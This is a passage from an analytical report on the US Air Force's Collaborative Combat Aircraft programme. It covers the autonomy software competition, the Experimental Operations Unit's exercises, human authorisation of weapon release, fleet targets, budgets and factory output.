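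The competition also affects airmen, who are developing tactics with programs that may lose, and the winner may have different strengths. General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the panel that mission autonomy will "change quite a bit between now and fielding". Some of the airmen's work will carry over because A-GRA is meant to give pilots the same controls whichever program is flying, but they may still have to learn how the jet will carry out their orders under the winning program.

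The aircraft could also limit the software. If the best mission software in 2029 needs more computing power or a better radar than the first CCAs carry, the Air Force will have to modify the aircraft, and the claim that upgrades take weeks won't apply.

The U.S. Air Force (2024) reported that it had worked on dozens of open standards for more than 20 years and still had unsolved problems putting them into practice. A-GRA has already got further than a standard that exists only on paper, since several companies have flown with it. Keeping it working through years of updates to two aircraft and several competing programs will be harder.

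The Air Force was probably right to put the aircraft ahead of the software. If the software is late, airmen can still use the jets to learn maintenance and practice simple missions, whereas even excellent software would have nothing to fly without the jets. This order may reduce delay, but it doesn't show that the software will be ready.

| What to watch | Software is keeping up | Jets are waiting for software |
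|---|---|---|
| End of the first contest phase, due around mid-December 2026 | The Air Force cuts the field to one or two on time | It extends the phase or keeps all three because none is close |
| Choice of main supplier, due by summer 2027 | The Air Force names one that meets its criteria for first operations | The date slips, or the Air Force relaxes the criteria |
| Moving to the other jet | The winning program flies both types within months | It works well on only one type |
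| Correcting faults that operators report | Days or weeks | Months, with a new round of flight tests each time |
| Use of the first production jets | Units fly them in groups with the chosen software | Units mostly fly them on flight autonomy, or store them |

How long it takes to correct faults would be especially informative, because the case for buying the jets first depends on it. A poor first version matters little if the Air Force can improve it every week. But if each correction takes six months, a program that starts two years short of what pilots need will get only four chances to catch up in those two years.

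## Forming units, tactics and rules for human control

Even with good software, a CCA is no use in a war until airmen know how to launch it, repair it and fight alongside it, and someone has clear authority to let it shoot. By early December 2026, the Air Force had shown that a small group of airmen could operate CCAs with very little equipment. But it had barely started learning how to fight with them and was still deciding how to organize and maintain the units that would own them.

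### The unit that works out the tactics

The Experimental Operations Unit (EOU) at Nellis grew out of a detachment that had operated since 2023, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). In June 2025 the Air Force raised it to the equivalent of a squadron. Task & Purpose reported that the unit planned to start with simulations at Nellis and later check the results in real flights.

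Pilots in crewed squadrons learn tactics that earlier pilots refined over decades, but nobody has fought with a CCA. Someone has to decide how far ahead of an F-22 it should fly, whether it or the F-22 should shoot first, and what it should do if the data link drops halfway through an attack. The answers depend on which CCA model and autonomy software the pilot has. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said in February 2026 that the aircraft and mission autonomy programs are "not equal" and that the unit would use each for what it does best.

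At that point the EOU had no aircraft and had produced "a bunch of whiteboard ideas", as Jensen put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. General Dale White said at the same conference that airmen would begin experimenting with CCAs in the summer. They began in April, earlier than he had predicted.

### Edwards in April: airmen take over the jet

In the week of 5 April, a YFQ-44A flew from Anduril's test site in Southern California to Edwards Air Force Base, where the EOU took over. Its airmen checked the jet before and after each flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave it tasks on the ground and in the air. They flew it daily from a simulated forward base without the facilities of a large one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

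Operators used a rugged laptop, the main piece of ground equipment, to upload the mission plan, start the jet's automatic taxi and takeoff, send new orders during the flight and collect the data afterwards. The laptop was part of Menace-T, Anduril's portable command system, which the company said fitted in "two Pelican cases and a laptop". Anduril also said that a handful of maintainers with a few days of training kept the jet flying.

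Jensen said that EOU members ran the event "from start to finish" and that a warfighter, rather than an engineer or test pilot, controlled the jet on every sortie. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* also reports that Anduril's staff handed over operations entirely. But an Air Force photograph from Edwards shows Anduril technicians working on the jet with the airmen, so the unit probably had some maintenance help.

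The exercise is good evidence that a new CCA unit won't need many people to launch its jets. It is much weaker evidence about upkeep, because one week with a prototype doesn't show which parts will wear out after hundreds of flights or how many mechanics a whole squadron will need. The Air Force was still in the early stages of planning upkeep in October, four months after it ordered the jets into production, according to *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026).

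### Creech in July: operating from small bases

The EOU's next exercise with CCAs was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44 took part, though AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* mentions only the YFQ-44. *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (Rogoway and Altman, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that military operators were running ground and flight operations for both types from 20 to 24 July. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) includes an Air Force photograph of a YFQ-42A coming in to land there on 22 July.

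The airmen were practicing Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan for surviving missile attacks on its bases. The plan spreads aircraft over many small airfields and keeps moving them, so that an enemy can't destroy a whole squadron by hitting one runway. Every extra airfield needs fuel, weapons and people, so a jet that needs little of each is valuable. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026), the exercise helped the unit learn how well the jets could be "serviced and relaunched".

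"Multiple sorties" over a few days can't establish that a jet is reliable, although the Air Force said the flights demonstrated "reliability and extended range". Creech was also an easy place to try this because it is the main American base for drones.

The EOU had just tried the same ideas in a more realistic place, working with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which is outside the CCA program, during Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a flight with a crewed F-15EX and a trial of a temporary refueling and rearming point on Rota, a small island near Guam. CCAs may have to operate from islands like this in a war with China.

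Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center watched the exercise at Creech. Operational testers usually do their main work late in a program, checking whether a nearly finished weapon works for ordinary crews. The center's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that attending exercises like this one lets the center collect data for decisions on fielding CCAs "well ahead of the normal process".

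This could save a lot of time, but it may weaken an important check. When Jensen described the plan in February, he left out the usual formal operational test, and White said the omission was deliberate. Independent testers who design their own trial can look for conditions in which the jet fails, whereas observers see only what the unit has chosen to practice. If the Air Force bases its declaration of initial operational capability mainly on such exercises, the declaration will be weaker evidence of how the jet would perform in combat than it would be for an older fighter.

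### Flying together and fighting together

Crewed fighters have flown with uncrewed jets many times, but these flights tested different things.

| Date | Crewed fighter | Uncrewed jet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (date of report) | F-22 | MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA | The pilot controlled the drone from the cockpit |
| February 2026 (date of announcement) | F-22 | MQ-20 | The drone took commands from the pilot |
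| May 2026 | F-35, parked on the ground | MQ-20, in flight | The F-35 sent it tactical commands |
| Summer 2026 | F-15EX | MQ-28 | They flew together in the Pacific |
| July 2026 | Types not published | CCAs at Creech | They flew in the same local airspace |
| September 2026 (date of report) | Several Air Force fighters | FQ-42A | They flew together |
| October 2026 (date of report) | F-22 | FQ-44A | The pilot directed the jet through simulated combat tasks |

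The MQ-20 flights mainly tested the controls and the data link. C. Mark Brinkley of General Atomics called the drone "a perfect CCA surrogate" in Defense One (2025). It is a good surrogate for checking whether a pilot can send an order and the software can carry it out, but it can't show how well an actual CCA keeps up with a maneuvering F-22, or what the F-22's pilot will need to know about the CCA's fuel and weapons.

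Flying in formation tests safety, because pilots need to know that the CCA will hold its position and keep its distance. It doesn't require the aircraft to help each other. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, still described real teaming trials in September as "on the horizon".

To fight together, the crewed and uncrewed jets have to respond to each other's actions. An F-22 might stay back with its radar off while a CCA ahead of it finds the enemy, and the F-22 pilot might then send a different CCA to attack from the side. The October flight came closest to this. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, calls it a key milestone because F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs from the air. The flight came about a year after an F-22 pilot first directed the MQ-20, which is a useful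 measure of how long it takes to move from a surrogate to the real aircraft.

Mission software has also flown several CCAs in formation, as Stassis reported in November. In a war, a pilot would have to direct a group like that while flying a fighter and avoiding missiles, and the enemy would be jamming the link.

### Emerald Flag

The Air Force planned to bring more of these pieces together in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. Emerald Flag, which the test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has run since 2020, focuses on the networks that connect aircraft and commanders. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, said in September that the unit had not yet taken CCAs to a large-force exercise.

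Bartlett expected two new things from it. The unit would demonstrate every step of a CCA mission live, and CCAs would join older fighters and stealth fighters in an attack meant to win control of the air. The CCAs' part would be small, and Bartlett cared as much about trust as about whether the radio and buttons worked. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it means success in December won't show that CCAs can change the outcome of a large battle.

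Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for the exercise. Trevithick and Altman point out that neither type can refuel in flight, so the trip also gave outsiders a new indication of their range. A jet that can fly that far could fly out roughly 890 miles and return, or less if it carried weapons or had to fight on the way. The Air Force also had to get clearance to send uncrewed jets across the country.

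The jets had reached Florida by 3 December, and the Air Force had not announced a result. If it releases details, the most useful would be how often pilots had to correct a CCA and whether they changed their own tactics because they had one. A count of simulated kills would be easier to publish but would depend heavily on how the organizers set up the enemy.

### How many jets one pilot can direct

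The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to handle. Kendall's planning figure in 2023 was two per fighter. Others have since suggested ratios from three to eight (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, said that operators already face a "massive cognitive load". Cropsey warned that with CCAs the service could end up "drowning people in the data" from all the connected sensors. Cropsey wants directing a CCA to be like using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate.

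The number of CCAs a pilot can control depends on how many decisions the software can handle. Suppose that in a fight each CCA needs 10 seconds of its pilot's attention every minute. Two CCAs would take up a third of the pilot's time, but eight would need 80 seconds every minute, which is impossible. For eight to take up only a third of the pilot's time, each could need no more than 2.5 seconds a minute, so the software would have to handle three-quarters of the decisions that the pilot used to make.

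Averages also understate the difficulty. An attack brings all the CCAs into range at about the same time, so several are likely to need a decision at once, when the pilot is busiest. The number of jets a pilot can direct on a quiet patrol is therefore a poor guide to the number a pilot can direct in a battle.

The evidence from simulators is encouraging but limited. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that early CCA pilots came to ask for less information and control through repeated practice, especially in virtual missions, which lowered their workload. But the officials who described this change did not give the number of pilots, the scenario or a measure of workload, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was or whether it would hold in harder combat. Pilots may also have asked for less because the simulated CCAs behaved well. If the real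 software makes more mistakes, pilots will have reason to watch it more closely.

Wargames could help the Air Force decide what mix of aircraft to buy and how to use it. Brigadier General David Epperson said in February that the Air Force Warfare Center was running them for this purpose and would check the ideas in tests and exercises. Without knowing the rules and assumptions behind those games, forecasters should treat the results as weak evidence, because CCAs can look very effective in a wargame simply because its designers assumed that the software works.

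### Squadrons, maintenance and live flying

General Wilsbach told senators during his confirmation as chief of staff that the Air Force would put CCAs in independent squadrons instead of adding them to fighter squadrons. According to a summary by AIAA, the main American society for aerospace engineers, he added that the Air Force Reserve and Air National Guard might form CCA squadrons too.

Independent squadrons would let mechanics specialize, and their CCAs could support F-22s one week and F-35s the next. The CCAs could also take off from separate airfields and meet the fighters in the air, which Epperson and Colonel Helfrich have both called an advantage. But pilots might rarely train with the people who prepare their CCAs. In mixed squadrons, pilots and CCA crews would work together every day, but every fighter base would need to support another type of aircraft.

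The Air Force plans to base a CCA Aircraft Readiness Unit at Beale. Keeping jets ready to send is a different job from training pilots to fight with them. The unit could supply jets to fighter squadrons elsewhere, or become the model for squadrons that deploy and fight on their own.

Jensen has used the phrase "autonomous fighter squadrons" and says the EOU is studying which existing specialists could staff them and which jobs would need new training. Staffing could affect the schedule more than the choice of tactics could. If existing drone crews and fighter mechanics can do the work after a short course, the Air Force can form a squadron about as quickly as it receives jets, but if it has to create a new career field, it will first need instructors and a school.

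A larger reorganization could also change who is in charge of CCAs. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would create its own component of it. The command could give CCAs a powerful sponsor, but if it took control of CCA units, it could also separate them from the fighter pilots who are supposed to lead them.

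The Air Force also has to decide how much CCAs should fly in peacetime. Human pilots lose skill when they don't fly, but software doesn't, so there is a good case for storing most of the jets to save fuel and parts. Cropsey wants to do the trial and error "in the virtual space" before putting people at risk. Kendall also sees simulations and exercises as the key to trust between operators and CCAs (Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

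Pilots and mechanics still need real flights to practice working with CCAs. In a large attack, every pilot in the formation, including those who never give a CCA an order, has to trust the CCAs to stay in their assigned airspace. Live flying also exposes faults that don't appear in a simulator, such as the autopilot error that destroyed a YFQ-42A.

The more often CCAs fly, the sooner the Air Force finds such faults. Suppose a serious fault appears once in every 1,000 flights. If 150 jets each flew once a month, the fleet would make 1,800 flights a year and encounter the fault about every seven months. If each jet flew once a quarter, the fleet would encounter it about every 20 months. An air force that keeps its CCAs in storage saves money but leaves more faults to be discovered in a war.

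### Who may authorize a shot

The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide whether a CCA releases a weapon, which is stricter than the Pentagon's policy. Cropsey spoke in December of "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions".

That policy is Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

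The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, and it doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, though officials have to put them through a review. The 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart for that review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. So the rule that a human must authorize each CCA shot is stricter than the directive, and the Pentagon could relax it without a change in the law by Congress.

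The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remained the best guide to the rules.

In July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. CCAs could reach the same point once their software can reliably tell enemies from friends. The United States may therefore be able to let CCAs choose targets well before it does so, and outsiders may not notice when it gains that ability.

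Jamming is the most likely reason for the rule to change. An enemy could jam the data link after a pilot assigns a target to a CCA but before the pilot authorizes the shot. If the CCA then has to hold its fire, an enemy with a good jammer can stop it from attacking without shooting it down. The Air Force could reduce this problem by letting pilots give permission earlier, such as "fire at this aircraft once it is in range", which would still leave the choice of target to a human.

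But human authorization can also be broad. If a pilot could authorize a CCA to fire at any hostile aircraft in a certain area for the next ten minutes, a human would have given permission, but software would choose the targets. The CCA would then be an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. A forecaster would therefore learn little from an announcement that humans authorize every use of force, unless it also included how specific the authorization has to be.

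A high ratio of CCAs to pilots would create similar pressure. A pilot with two CCAs may have time to check each target before approving a shot, but one with eight might approve whatever the software recommends. The human decision would then be a formality, even though the rule had not changed.

A Senate panel has approved a framework that would make the requirement more specific. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene, give operators enough information to monitor what is happening, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The records would also help the EOU, because Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a flight why it did something. If the framework became law, companies would have to build these features into mission autonomy, which might slow development a little but would make mistakes easier to find.

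### Whether doctrine will be the slowest step

Many people close to the program expect the human side to be harder than the aircraft. Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, says the harder task will be turning the concept into something that operators trust and the service can support. Rogoway and Altman write that some of the biggest concerns are more about logistics, integration with crewed fighters and trust than about how CCAs will shoot down other aircraft. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes more generally that AI agents in the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with them.

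The EOU is meant to disprove this pessimistic view. Jensen argues that the traditional process takes 10 to 15 years largely because operators wait for engineers to finish testing before developing tactics. Jensen says it could take as little as two or three years if operators and engineers worked together from the start.

Whether the unit is on track depends on when the count starts. If it starts in 2023, when the detachment began, three years have already passed and the Air Force has no operational CCA squadron. If it starts in June 2025, when the EOU became a full unit, the work should be done between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If it starts in April 2026, when the unit held its first exercise with a CCA, the work should be done between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This last starting point is the fairest, because the unit couldn't test its ideas without an aircraft.

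The exercises give limited support to Jensen's claim. In eight months the EOU went from operating one borrowed YFQ-44A to taking both types across the country for a larger exercise. If it had waited for the companies to finish their tests, it would probably have started a year or two later. It can also report problems to the companies while they are still cheap to fix.

Helfrich argues more broadly that an 85 percent solution today is "infinitely better than a 100% solution that never arrives". That is true but not very helpful, because the usual alternative is a better solution a year or two later. An 85 percent solution may be enough for launching and servicing the jets, where airmen can improve as they go, but it clearly isn't enough for deciding when a CCA may shoot near friendly aircraft.

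The choice of mission autonomy is more likely than doctrine to delay the first operational unit, since the EOU can't finish its tactics until it knows which software the jets will use. Doctrine probably won't cause a delay, because a few selected people can learn quickly and start with simple tactics, such as having CCAs carry extra missiles.

A force large enough to affect a major war would require training many more people. At two CCAs per fighter, the goal of 500 CCAs would mean preparing the pilots of 250 fighters to lead them, along with the mechanics and planners who support them. The EOU's speed is weak evidence of how fast that would happen, because hundreds of ordinary pilots have other training to do and will have less contact with the engineers.

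Other air forces can copy the EOU more easily than they can copy the jets. They would need a few dozen capable people, a simulator and one or two prototypes, and they could start before their own aircraft were ready. The Netherlands, which joined the CCA program in October 2025, already had observers at Creech.

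## Building hundreds of aircraft

The June 2026 production contracts did not commit the Air Force to a particular fleet size. The Air Force disclosed neither the cost nor the size of the order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, and Anduril described its contract as a structure for buying more batches over several years. The first shortage is likely to be money, which Congress has to provide for each batch. Suppliers also have to deliver engines and other parts, factories have to assemble the jets, and the Air Force needs missiles, mechanics and bases for them.

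### The targets

| Target | When officials gave it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 "on order or delivered" by 2029 | April 2024 | An aim |
| More than 150 by the end of the decade | June 2026 | An aim, with a budget plan for the same number behind it |
| At least 500 in service by 2032 | September 2026 | An aim |
| About 1,000 eventually | March 2023, repeated in June 2026 | An aim with no date |

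Jets counted toward Kendall's 2024 target as soon as the Air Force ordered them, so the target was easier to meet than it sounds. He also told Congress that the Air Force might eventually buy 1,000 to 2,000 jets, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The target of 150 has the firmest basis. In April 2026, Meink, Wilsbach and Saltzman told Congress in the *Department of the Air Force Posture Statement Fiscal Year 2027* that the Air Force was on a path to "procure over 150 CCA" within the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which runs to September 2031. In June the U.S. Air Force gave the same number but moved the date to the end of the decade. Officials may have sped up the schedule, or they may just have been speaking loosely. The plan isn't binding, because Congress votes on one year at a time and the Pentagon revises the plan every year.

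Meink's target of 500 is much more demanding because it counts only jets in service, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports. The April plan almost certainly didn't include the money for it, since a plan to buy 500 jets wouldn't be described as "over 150". Most of the money for the other 350 would have to be in the next five-year plan, which the Pentagon should send to Congress in 2027. Forecasters can use that plan to judge how serious the target is.

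Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* reports a second figure of 1,000, which is a goal for all new autonomous aircraft by 2032. This seems to combine the 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, cheaper drones that the Air Force wants as eventual replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper.

### What Congress has paid for

Until fiscal 2027, nearly all CCA money went to research and development.

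| Fiscal year | Procurement | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | About $1.08 billion for 2024 and 2025 together |
| 2026 | About $16 million for modifications, none for new aircraft | $827 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $996.5 million, plus $150.5 million in advance for 2028 | About $1.37 billion |

The procurement figures come from the Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of everything it wants to buy. The combined research figure of about $1.08 billion is an inference. It subtracts the 2026 money from the almost $1.91 billion in development spending since fiscal 2024 reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The U.S. Air Force's *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF* gives a 2027 total of $2.7 billion, about $200 million more than the figures in the table,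 so it probably includes some related spending.

Congress does not appear to have approved any of the 2027 money by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee voted 34–27 for its defense bill on 24 June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026), but a committee vote doesn't provide any money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft on 15 November. DefenseScoop still called the CCA money a request on 1 December.

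A late budget would hurt CCA more than most programs. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and normally bars the Pentagon from starting new production. Congress can make exceptions, but without one the Air Force couldn't buy its first batch. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal 2025 was the first time the US military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution. If that happened again, the first batch could slip by up to a year.

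In the same statement, the committee warns the Pentagon against using multiyear contracts for programs that lack "design maturity or proven production ability". These contracts commit the government to several years of purchases so that companies can buy parts in bulk and invest in their factories. The warning is about weapons in general, but it applies to CCAs until General Atomics and Anduril have built them in quantity.

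The 2027 request has one advantage over earlier funding, which is that the Air Force put all of the procurement money in its regular budget, where a program needs to be to receive money every year. In fiscal 2026, $677 million of the CCA money came from a one-time spending law and only $151 million from the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase*.

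### What one aircraft costs

The Air Force hasn't published a price. Kendall's goal was about $30 million, and Colonel Helfrich said in March 2026 that "we are doing much better than that". Older estimates went as low as $5 million, but they covered a wide range of possible aircraft, so they are of little use for estimating the price of the two that the Air Force chose.

At $30 million each, the $996.5 million requested for 2027 would buy 33 jets. Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, rounded this down to 30 in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), because the first aircraft off a production line usually cost more than later ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated about 40 if the price fell below $25 million, but noted that the request also includes some spare parts.

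Spare parts and other extras could greatly reduce the number of CCAs the Air Force can buy. An F-35A costs about $83 million in its current production lot, but the Air Force is requesting $5.28 billion for 38 of them in 2027, or $139 million each. If extras raised the cost of a CCA by the same proportion, a $25 million jet would cost $42 million with extras included, and the 2027 request would buy only 24. The markup should be smaller for a simpler aircraft, so 30 to 35 is a reasonable guess for the first batch.

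### How fast the factories would have to build

Suppose the Air Force has 150 CCAs at the end of 2030 and 500 at the end of 2032. The companies would have to deliver 350 jets in two years, or 175 a year. If the Air Force reached 150 a year earlier, the companies would have three years and could average 117 a year.

They would also have to replace jets lost in training. The fleet would average about 325 aircraft while growing from 150 to 500, so a 2 percent loss rate would mean replacing six or seven jets a year. The Air Force has not published an expected loss rate, so the rates below are only illustrations.

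| When the Air Force has 150 | Deliveries a year with no losses | With 2 percent lost each year | With 5 percent lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 117 | 123 | 133 |
| End of 2030 | 175 | 182 | 191 |

If each jet flew once a month, losing 5 percent of them a year would mean a crash about every 240 flights. That would be a terrible safety record for a mature aircraft, but perhaps not for a new one that the Air Force is willing to risk. Training losses matter less to the schedule than a one-year delay in reaching 150 aircraft.

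If "by 2032" in Meink's target means by the start of that year, the companies would have only one year to deliver 350 more jets after reaching 150 at the end of 2030, which few factories could do.

To average 175 jets a year, the companies would also have to increase production steeply. If they delivered 65 in 2030 and doubled that to 130 in 2031, they would still need to deliver 220 in 2032. For comparison, the Air Force's 2027 request covers 108 aircraft, excluding CCAs, B-21 bombers and a few small hand-launched drones.

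Anduril says its production line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year. If so, General Atomics would need to add only 25 a year to reach 175, and Anduril alone could supply the 117 a year needed on the earlier schedule. Aerospace America, the magazine of the aerospace engineering society AIAA, more cautiously describes Anduril's Ohio factory as "sized to deliver" up to 150 a year as production begins. A factory of that size might not yet have the workers and parts to build that many.

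So far there is very little output to judge by. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, reported that the first jet built in Ohio came off the line on 27 July 2026, four months after production started there. The $1 billion factory, which Anduril announced in January 2025, was therefore working ahead of its planned July start. The four months aren't evidence that Anduril can build only three jets a year, because the first jet is always slow to build. Meink said in September that both companies' jets had begun coming off their production lines, but General Atomics has given no comparable annual figure.

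### What could run short first

Appropriations are the most likely limit, both now and around 2030. At $25 million each, 175 jets a year would cost about $4.4 billion annually, more than four times the 2027 procurement request and nearly as much as the Air Force wants to spend on F-35s in 2027. Because the companies need time to build the jets, Congress would have to provide most of that money between about fiscal 2029 and 2031. The United States can afford this, but the Air Force also wants new bombers, a new crewed fighter and new nuclear missiles in the same years.

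Engines are the hardest limit for outsiders to assess. The FQ-44A reportedly uses a Williams International FJ44, a business-jet engine, while General Atomics had not said who makes the FQ-42A's engine when *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) was published. Using an engine already in production saves years of development, but business-jet makers want the same engines. Pratt & Whitney, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Rolls-Royce are all developing engines for cheap uncrewed aircraft. Pratt & Whitney's will produce up to 1,800 pounds of thrust, less than half the roughly 4,000 pounds that Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* gives for the FQ-44A's engine. These new engines may help with later, smaller CCAs, but they probably won't relieve a shortage for the current aircraft.

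A missile shortage wouldn't delay deliveries, but it could make the jets much less useful. If each CCA carried two AIM-120s, a fleet of 500 would need 1,000 missiles to load once, and crewed fighters use the same missile. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks, and its bill would put $40.6 billion into multiyear contracts for nine munitions, including the AIM-120 (*Defense, 2027*). Without more missiles, adding CCAs would mostly spread the existing stock over more aircraft. This would still help in the first hours of a war, when the number of aircraft in the air can matter more than the number of missiles in storage.

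The Air Force will probably need more maintainers after the jets arrive. A single maintainer prepared a YFQ-44A for its next flight during the April exercise at Edwards, according to Aerospace America, but major repairs are a bigger concern. Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who runs Air Force Materiel Command, said in October that its sustainment center was about 2,600 positions short and that the Air Force had a $14 billion "hole" in spare parts, as Harper reported. The same amount would buy 500 CCAs at $28 million each. New jets won't need major overhauls for years, but they will need spare parts and will compete for them with older aircraft that already don't have enough.

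Bases in the United States are probably the easiest of these problems to solve. In April 2026 the Air Force had not decided where most CCAs would go or who would maintain them, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026), and its backlog of repairs to bases and other facilities had reached nearly $50 billion. But the Air Force can store CCAs in crates, some of them at forward bases, and a crated jet needs much less space and attention than a fighter that flies every week. Bases near China are harder to provide because an enemy can attack them.

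### Increment 2 and Talon Blue

The Air Force could also add aircraft through Increment 2, but probably not many by 2032. As many as six designs could go forward when the concept work ends, which Novelly reported could be by May 2027. In Increment 1, the Air Force ordered production 26 months after choosing builders. If it chose builders in May 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would order Increment 2 aircraft in July 2029 and probably receive the first ones in 2030. That leaves little time to build hundreds by 2032, although starting with a more mature design would help.

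Northrop Grumman is trying to have such a design ready. Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, reported on 3 October that the company's Talon Blue, a separate aircraft from its Talon IQ software testbed, had made its first flight. Northrop lost both rounds of the contest to build Increment 1 aircraft, although it can still sell mission autonomy for them. Talon Blue is its main hope of building a later CCA. A flying prototype gives the Air Force another option, but it doesn't count toward any fleet target unless someone orders it. Lockheed Martin has a stealthier design, Vectis, which it expected to fly in 2027.

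The Air Force has wavered on what it wants from Increment 2. It first planned a sophisticated, stealthy aircraft, then reconsidered after wargames suggested that many simpler ones would be more valuable in the Pacific. Meink said in 2025 that he would like the price to be "substantially less" than $30 million, "maybe half". Army Recognition, however, describes the debate as moving toward stealthier aircraft that can fly deeper into enemy airspace. Both accounts could be right, since the Air Force could choose more than one design.

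One industry official told Tirpak that CCAs without some stealth would be "expensive cannon fodder". Whether that's true depends on how much more often these cheaper jets would be shot down than stealthier ones. The average cost of aircraft lost per mission is the price of the jet multiplied by its chance of being lost. For a $30 million jet with a 5 percent chance of being lost, that is $1.5 million. A $15 million jet costs the same per mission if its chance is 10 percent. So at half the price, the cheaper jet is the better buy only if it is less than twice as likely to be lost, assuming that both do the job equally well.

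Nobody outside the Air Force can calculate this properly, because loss rates depend on Chinese defenses and on classified details of the aircraft. The official also works in an industry that would profit from more expensive jets. But the argument is still a good reason not to judge an uncrewed fleet by purchase price alone.

In March 2026, General Dale White also raised the question of whether the Air Force should build more Increment 1 jets or put the money into Increment 2. Waiting might produce a better or cheaper aircraft, but the factories could run short of work in the meantime and lose trained workers. More Increment 1 orders would be the better sign for aircraft numbers before 2032.

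### Whether cheap mass is achievable

Supporters of CCA have a good case that the United States can build these aircraft in large numbers. The price has reportedly fallen below the original goal, whereas the price of military aircraft more often rises during development. The jets have no cockpit, and one of the designs uses a commercial engine. Two companies are competing for each batch, and Anduril built its factory before it had a production contract. Keeping most of the jets in storage would also leave more money to buy others.

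Air Force leaders have also given managers a strong reason to control costs. Meink and colleagues told Congress that they would treat any program that missed its cost or production targets as a failure, even if the technology worked. If they apply that rule consistently, it would help managers refuse the extra features that usually make an aircraft more expensive.

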